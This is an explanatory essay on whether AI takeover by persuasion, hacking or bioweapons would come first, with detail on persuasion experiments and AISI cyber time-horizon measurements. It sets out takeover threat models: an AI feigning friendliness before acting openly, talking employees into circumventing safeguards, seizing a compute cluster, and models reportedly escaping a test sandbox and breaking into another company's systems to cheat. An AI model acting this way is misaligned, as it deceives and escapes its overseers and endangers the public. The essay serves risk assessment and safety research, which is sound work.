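# Why AI persuasion, cyber and bioweapon capabilities resist comparison on a common scale

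## What it means to say that one route to AI takeover comes first

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system escapes human control and gains decisive power over people who oppose it. Writers on the subject usually start from the abilities an AI would need, and three come up often: persuading people, breaking into computers ("cyber") and making biological weapons. The takeover threshold for each ability is the level at which an AI could use it to gain such power. People disagree about which threshold AI will cross first. A claim that it will cross one before another is an ordering claim.

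### The three routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list of such abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers" as intelligence amplification (an AI raising its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Persuasion corresponds to social manipulation and cyber to hacking. Biological weapons have no entry of their own and belong under technology research, which Bostrom thought useful partly for creating military force. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

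On the persuasion route, the AI gets people to do what it cannot do itself. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) worried that a rogue AI might talk employees of an AI company into circumventing the company's safeguards, or might manipulate users in large numbers. To persuade an employee, the AI would have to overcome the influence of colleagues, security rules and the employee's own second thoughts. To persuade a whole public, it would have to contend with newspapers, political parties and rival persuaders, some of them with AI of their own. AI can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence still requires an audience and a place on the platforms people use, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

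On the cyber route, the AI takes control of machines. Bostrom wrote that an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. Its opponents are the people who run and repair those machines, including security teams, software firms and intelligence services, and ultimately anyone who can reach the power switch. *Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, defines one such victory, "full subversion", as an AI controlling an entire cluster of computers, including the controls for switching them on and off, so that people could shut it down only by physically altering the equipment. AI models have already managed escape and intrusion, a small part of this route that is still far from decisive power. On 21 July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had found a way out of their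 isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

On the biological route, the AI causes a pathogen to be produced and released. It would have to design or copy the organism, obtain materials, find people or robots to do the laboratory work, and spread the pathogen. It would face human opponents, such as the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA and the agencies that respond to outbreaks. It would also face physical constraints, since good advice does not replace biological materials and experiments. A devastating attack would not by itself amount to a takeover, because the AI would still need electricity and working computers afterwards. Scott Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, imagined hostile AIs hurrying to build their own industrial base so that they could kill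 all humans "without the lights going out".

An AI need not pick one route. In the sequence Bostrom sketched, the AI first prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping if necessary, and then acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Persuasion and hacking suit the secret stage, and a pathogen suits the open one. A capability threshold is therefore unclear unless its author specifies what the AI would use the capability for. For example, an AI would need much less hacking skill to escape than to take over by hacking alone.

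### Some ordering claims

The best-known claim about persuasion comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who predicted in a post of 25 October 2023 that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that events had proved him right. But the prediction is hard to falsify, because the post doesn't specify the level at which persuasion becomes superhuman.

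A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* guessed instead that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because answers in those fields can be verified, while feedback on whether an argument has changed someone's mind comes slowly. The commenter then had doubts, because language models could already write fairly persuasive arguments.

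Alexander predicted that "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism". His reasons were that AI was making especially quick progress at coding, that hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He found this order hopeful because governments would have to face hard questions about AI security when AI mastered hacking, and might have some regulation in place by the time it mastered bioweapons. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar sequence in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that cyber risks had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

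None of these claims is quite about which route to takeover comes first. Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence and did not mention hacking or pathogens. Alexander was writing about the moment when people become frightened, and one of his reasons, the number of hackers, concerns human criminals and has no bearing on an AI acting alone. Amodei was writing about risks to public safety, most of which fall well short of a seizure of power. Applying any of these claims to takeover requires assuming that the order at a low level of ability still holds at a much higher one. That assumption could be wrong, because hacking might become a nuisance years before biology does and yet take longer to make a takeover possible.

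### Threshold, position and rate

An ordering claim has three parts, whether or not its author spells them out: a threshold for each route, the present position of AI on that route, and the rate at which AI is moving. If the rate is steady, simple arithmetic connects them. Write *T* for the threshold, *P* for the present position and *r* for the gain per year. The time left is then

(*T* − *P*) / *r*

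and the route with the smallest result comes first. A comparison of two routes takes six quantities, and a ranking of all three takes nine.

The threshold is the hardest of these to set. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that attempting takeover is rational for an AI only if the attempt has a realistic chance of success. But a realistic chance might be one in twenty or nine in ten, and the threshold moves with the choice. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* treats the threshold as a checklist, and claims that takeover by persuasion becomes possible once AIs have every dangerous capability on a stated list. Both approaches face a difficulty that the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group guide. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans enormous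 physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase in the ages before humans appeared had brought no such gain. If he is right, power does not grow in proportion to ability, and nobody can find a takeover threshold just by extending a curve of test scores.

Position and rate are easier to estimate, at least once someone has settled on a measure. Dean defined a "hacking horizon" as the length of time such that an AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people that long. He then estimated its current value and projected it through December 2027. This supplies the position and rate for the cyber route, but dating a takeover also requires an argument for the threshold, which is how long a horizon would be enough.

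Thresholds can also move. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI tools for persuasion to improve gradually and slowly while defences against them improved as well. If better defences raise the threshold by *d* each year, the time left becomes (*T* − *P*) / (*r* − *d*). For example, an AI at *P* = 40 that gains *r* = 20 a year reaches a threshold of *T* = 100 in three years if the threshold stays fixed, in six if it rises by 10 a year, and never if it rises by 20 a year.

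### First, more advanced and more dangerous

The claim that one route to AI takeover comes first is a claim about dates. An ability that is less advanced today can still reach the takeover threshold sooner if it improves faster, so the evidence people often cite, that one ability is more advanced, doesn't settle the question. Similarly, a driver 100 kilometres from home who travels at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in one hour, while a walker only 20 kilometres away, at 5 kilometres an hour, takes four. "More advanced" is also ambiguous, since it can mean closer to the takeover threshold or further above the ordinary human level. An AI might argue better than most people and still be nowhere near able to gain power through persuasion, while an AI that is mediocre beside the best human hackers might be closer to doing irreversible damage.

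Calling one risk "more dangerous" than another also involves judging how bad the outcome would be and how well people could cope with it. Amodei treated this separately from the order in which he expected the risks to arrive. In a footnote, he wrote that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse. He therefore expected the potentially graver risk to come later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Altman, Amodei and three other AI leaders signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons. Signing was consistent with Altman's earlier view that persuasion would come early and with Amodei's that cyber would come first, and the letter is not evidence that biology will come first.

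CSIS's terms make the same separation. A "gate" is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a "ladder" is the stock of skills, money, materials and access with which that actor can reach it. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to bring about, not how terrible it would be. Actors start with different ladders, so the same model might leave a novice far below a gate and lift a state laboratory over it.

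A harm threshold differs from a takeover threshold. Karnofsky looked for AI capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Society has survived worse, including COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output according to estimates he cited. An AI could therefore cross his threshold in biology or cyber without being able to take over.

### What a test result stands for

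A capability measure is a test score for an ability, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. It gives the position *P* only if the test measures the ability that matters for the threshold.

Some tests measure the AI alone, and others measure people who use it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. Karnofsky described the ideal experiment for biology, which nobody could safely run in full. Capable people without deep expertise would try to produce a weapon, some with the AI and some without it, and both groups would have the same equipment, textbooks and search engines. The difference in their success is the uplift. If 30 in 100 succeeded with AI and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift would be 10 percentage points, or a success rate one and a half times as high. The result depends on who takes part, because an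 expert has less to gain than a beginner. Uplift also measures what people and the AI achieve together, while a takeover threshold concerns what the AI could do for its own ends, perhaps with no willing human partner. A large uplift is therefore only indirect evidence that an AI has reached such a threshold.

A test's validity is the degree to which its results reflect the ability or outcome it is meant to measure. A written driving exam has some validity because someone who fails it is probably not ready for the road, but someone who passes may still be unable to park. Karnofsky takes a similar view of AI tests. Failing an easy test, such as answering questions about pathogens, is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing shows little. He proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through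 a safe task as difficult as making a bioweapon. He wrote that even a model that passes these tests under controlled conditions may not raise risk in the world.

### Types of scale

Even a perfectly valid test doesn't settle what one may do with the score. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. On the lowest, the nominal scale, numbers are only labels, as on football shirts, where player 10 is a different person from player 5 but not twice as much of anything.

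An ordinal scale shows which of two things is greater, but not how much greater. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, as are ratings of low, medium and high. The winner of a race may have led by a second or by ten minutes. One could relabel the first three places 1, 5 and 70 and lose nothing, because any change that preserves the order is allowed. Averages are risky on such a scale because, as Stevens warned, they go wrong to the extent that the steps differ in size.

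An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but a zero set by convention. The rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 68 and 50 °F. The scale allows any conversion of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Calendar dates are also on an interval scale, so we can count the years between two events but can't call one date double another.

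Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero. Only the unit can be changed (*x*′ = *ax*), so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Ratio scales allow all the comparisons, including "three times as much".

The type of scale depends on what the number stands for. The number of correct answers in an exam is on a ratio scale when used as a count, since 40 answers are twice as many as 20. But it may be only ordinal as a measure of knowledge, because the last ten questions may be far harder than the first ten. The share of tasks that an AI completes may likewise be only an ordinal measure of its capability.

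The formula for the time left subtracts one level from another and assumes that a year's gain is the same size anywhere on the scale, so it needs at least an interval scale. On such a scale the units cancel, and the answer in years is the same whichever version of the scale one uses. On an ordinal scale, an observer could still record when an ability passed a threshold, because that requires only order. But the observer could not forecast when it will do so from the remaining gap, because the time taken to move from low to medium does not show how long the move from medium to high will take.

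## How persuasion is measured: opinion change after a short conversation

Tests of persuasion measure how far a conversation moves people's stated opinions. Most researchers use online survey experiments, and these produce most of the figures people quote for AI persuasiveness.

### The experiment step by step

One very large study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its participants were UK adults who take online surveys for pay. Each passed a short writing test, read a consent form and received a randomly chosen political issue. They then rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

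A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a treatment or control group. Participants in the treatment group talked with a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that was instructed to argue for a particular stance. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns. People could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again and received a debrief explaining the study.

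The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

effect = (mean second rating in the treatment group) − (mean second rating in the control group)

If the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 50, the AI has moved opinion by 9 percentage points (pp), meaning 9 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the conversation would be less reliable, because people often answer a little differently the second time even if they haven't heard an argument in between. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so both groups should drift by about the same amount, and subtracting one average from the other removes the drift. Researchers can still adjust statistically for the first rating to get a more precise estimate.

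A 9-point effect is an average, so it could come from everyone moving 9 points or from a tenth of the people moving 90 points while the rest did not move. It does not mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Because the scale stops at 100, someone who starts at 95 can move only 5 points closer to full agreement, so Hackenburg and colleagues began with issues on which public support was moderate.

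*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses much the same design to compare AI with expert human persuaders, in chats of about 10 to 14 minutes.

### How far opinions move

Across three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model, and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more.

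These figures give the position *P* for models of early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The experiments also provide some evidence about the rate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would bring about 3.2 if the trend continued. But the training developers add afterwards can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points. A forecast of persuasion based on computing power alone could therefore miss a jump larger than a hundredfold increase would bring.

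Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In their most successful method, one model drafts at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict opinion change, picks which one to send. This added 2.3 points on average to models that anyone can download. It also made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasion at that level does not require a leading laboratory's resources. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, added less than half a point. Instructing models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

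Many of those factual claims were wrong. The researchers had an AI fact-checker score 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, however, the share was 62% when the model had been told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims persuades better and also gets more of them wrong.

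To estimate the most these methods could achieve together, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A shift of 26 points can take someone from 40 (mild opposition) to 66 (mild support), which could matter a great deal in a close referendum. But it is hard to say where a takeover threshold would lie on this scale. Even a shift of 100 points would only mean that a person had gone from completely rejecting a statement to completely accepting it.

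Much of the change also fades. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A nine-point shift would therefore shrink to between three and four points.

### Opinions and actions

An AI seeking power would need people to do things for it, and people often agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments. An AI talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed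 only if they went to a separate web page and submitted their name and email address.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Unlike points on an opinion scale, these are percentages of people, so 19.7 means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 participants. In the first experiment, the conversation also led people to give the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. Participants could also raise money through a tedious task, clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversation increased this by only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

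The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. For each condition, the researchers calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. They then computed the correlation *r* between the two effects, which is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

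These correlations, however, rest on only fifteen conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively, so a fairly strong positive relation is still possible. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar gains in signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and random error in each estimate tends to hide any correlation. Finally, the correlations compare conditions, not individuals, so they do not show whether a person whose opinion shifts is more likely to sign.

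Other results make a real gap between attitudes and behaviour more plausible. Across the same 15 conditions, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (*r* = 0.87) but not with the effect on signing (*r* = −0.15). Fifteen conditions were therefore enough to reveal a very strong relation. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had.

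If this holds up, ranking models by opinion change is a poor guide to which of them could get people to act. An AI trying to build a following might do better by mobilising sympathisers than by converting opponents, and that success would barely show up on an opinion scale.

### Three subjects in three countries

Results on one topic may also not hold for another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their own company, Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline.

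Some participants considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, and others chose between two health supplements. Everyone first stated a preference from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to a model instructed to promote one option by manipulative means, and another third talked to a model with the same goal but no instructions to manipulate. The rest read one-sided arguments on cards instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants stated their preference again and could back it with part of their bonus, for example by donating to a campaign or paying for a trial of the supplement.

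The table compares the cards with the model instructed to manipulate. The columns on changing sides cover only people who initially opposed the option they then heard arguments for.

| Subject | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after AI | Committed money after cards | Committed money after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
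| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers summarised such results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the AI and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. For the cards, the numbers were 153 and 282, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for health.

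The model would have looked like a weak manipulator if tested only on supplements and a strong one if tested only on investments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Safety training may have made the model stiffer on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of investing. The health cards also looked like reviews from ordinary users, and they changed more minds than the cards on the other subjects.

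A persuasion score depends on both the AI and what researchers compare it with. After talking to the AI, a larger share of people changed sides on health than on public policy. But the AI's effect relative to the cards was smaller on health, because the cards were also more persuasive there.

Results also varied by country, with Indian participants responding significantly differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though their existing opinions strengthened less, which further suggests that opinions and actions do not always change together.

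More manipulation also did not reliably bring more success. In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions were about equally effective. Counting manipulative tactics therefore can't replace measuring how people respond to the model.

### Ethical limits

The funds, supplements and charities in these experiments were all fictitious. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI could talk people into harming themselves, but they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They therefore gave participants harmless choices with at most a few dollars at stake. Afterwards, participants watched a video about the study, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they understood it.

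Other researchers work under similar rules. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives. An ethics board approved the deception in advance, and participants consented and later learned what the incentive had been. The researchers kept to mild, legal kinds of harm and avoided subjects such as self-harm.

These rules can raise or lower the measured opinion change. People who know they are in a study may pay more attention to an argument than they would at home, or be more suspicious of it. Small stakes make it easy to go along with the AI. A short conversation leaves the AI little time to build trust, but the participant also has little time to reconsider or talk to a sceptical friend.

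In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind's statement on its study, Helen King presented the test materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world". King cautioned that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company was still exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

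### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificiality of the laboratory by testing AI persuasion on people who had not consented to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view, or about one delta for every 13 comments.

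*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose the one to publish. To personalise some replies, other AI models guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

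The moderators heard about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told the forum's users in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it also judged the risks minimal and the insights important, and saw no good reason to suppress publication.

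Critics rejected that weighing of risks and benefits. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote in a Bluesky post quoted by Retraction Watch that deceiving people without their consent "is not 'low risk'". The bioethicist Samia Hurst argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when the risks are low. A coalition of researchers, whose statement appears in the AI Incident Database, identified other victims, including the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated and the forum itself, whose members could no longer be sure that they were arguing with people.

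The researchers were right that announcing an AI account would have changed how people responded to it. But they could have approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That protects users but is less realistic than the Zurich experiment, because users never see the replies and so can't award them deltas.

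Even though the researchers did not get participants' consent, the experiment gave only limited evidence. They found that their AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters, according to Horizons. But the people it persuaded had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and a delta doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted or led to any action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university later said it would not publish the results. Swissinfo described plans for stricter ethical review, which would make a similar experiment harder to run.

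### Longer contact

Researchers can study hidden persuasion over a longer period if people sign up to use a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and enrolled 3,160 American voters. The voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began, long enough to get to know and trust it.

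For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a standard survey experiment.

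Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, they would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to make its case. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But that explains only a small part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60). A passing remark seems to be far less persuasive than a conversation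 devoted to the subject.

Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their conclusion seems reasonable for an AI trying to shift a whole electorate unnoticed, but it is much less reassuring about an AI trying to recruit one person. The chatbot in the experiment was not allowed to press its case at all, while an AI recruiter could choose a lonely or indebted target, return to the same subject every day, and offer friendship or money.

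### Acts that remain untested

Karnofsky's example of dangerous persuasion was an AI that talks a company's employee into circumventing its safeguards. In a faithful test, an AI would work on a real employee for months, and the employee would believe that the breach was real and might cost them their job. Asking for consent would put the employee on guard. Revealing afterward that the breach was staged would not undo months of pressure or the loss of what the employee thought was a friendship. Companies already send staff fake phishing emails and could probably run a somewhat longer exercise, but months of emotional manipulation would be much harder to justify.

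The same difficulty applies to blackmailing an official, inciting a crowd to violence or persuading a soldier to disobey orders. Researchers have tested far less demanding actions. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, and the petition researchers acknowledged that the behaviours they measured ask relatively little of people. Nobody knows how to convert a 20-point rise in signatures into the chance that an engineer will hand over a password. The DeepMind experiments also covered only text conversations between one person and one AI, so they provide little evidence about voice calls, video or attempts to influence a group. Akbulut and colleagues could let their model behave more aggressively when another AI played the participant, but a persuasion test is supposed to measure how humans react.

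Observational evidence, from events that researchers did not arrange, can fill some of these gaps. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Because the change was sudden, researchers could check whether Grok users' opinions shifted afterwards more than those of people who used other chatbots. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised experiment, because the two groups probably differed to begin with and may have followed different news.

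Observation can also cover higher stakes and longer contact. Court records of fraud, blackmail and espionage describe how people win a victim's trust over months, and similar records may one day exist for AI. A single well-documented case of an AI recruiting an insider would prove that this is possible, which no petition experiment can do. But known cases are a skewed sample. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of covert influence campaigns that used language models and attracted little attention, but a successful campaign might well have escaped notice. With private attempts, the failures are more likely to be missing, since someone who ignores a manipulative message may never report it. Without a count of the failures, even a proven success would not show whether the AI succeeds with one person in ten or one in ten thousand.

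## How cyber capability is measured: tasks completed and their length

Cyber researchers have more freedom than persuasion researchers because they can build a copy of a company's network, let an AI attack it, and then delete the copy. They can therefore test an attack itself, or at least large parts of one, and record whether it worked.

Evaluators measure cyber capability mainly with task suites and cyber ranges. A task suite is a collection of separate hacking problems, and a cyber range is a simulated network in which the AI must carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results from both.

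### Task suites and the time horizon

Each task in AISI's suite is a small, self-contained system with a security weakness. The model must find the weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, divided 70 of the suite's 96 tasks into four levels. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models were completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025.

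These levels are ordinal, so they don't show how large that advance was. For a finer measure, AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

The time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose an AI makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

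| Expert working time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% | 20% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, the usual choice for this purpose:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The invented results fit *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so 1 + *t*/4 must equal 1.25 and *t* is one hour. The same AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, so a horizon means little without its success rate. The ratio between the two horizons depends on *b*. If *b* were 2, the 50% horizon would still be four hours but the 80% horizon would be two.

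The curve is reliable only if the tasks vary widely in length. If a model passes or fails all of them, nobody can tell where its success rate starts to fall. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* therefore combined five sets of tasks, from commands that take a person under a minute to exercises that take several hours.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite, attempted with at most 2.5 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and evaluators cap them to limit cost and keep results comparable.

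### The doubling time

AISI plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitted an exponential curve. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

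Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI used results from METR, the research non-profit whose method most of these studies borrow, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, gave roughly five months.

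The horizons themselves agree much less well. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, while Lyptus found about three hours for two models released in February 2026. If the two results were comparable, horizons would have grown thirtyfold in eight months, doubling about every seven weeks, which is far faster than either study's own trend. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method, such as Peters allowing only one attempt per task. A trend within one study is therefore more reliable than one drawn by combining horizons from two.

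In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose well above AISI's trend and came close to the limit of what its task suite could measure. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. The suite's tasks are too short to show whether a model that never fails a 12-hour task has an 80% horizon of 20 hours or 200. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models. It said it was unclear whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

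### Cyber ranges

A range tests whether a model can link many such skills. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In results from May 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, counts seven steps in the industrial attack.

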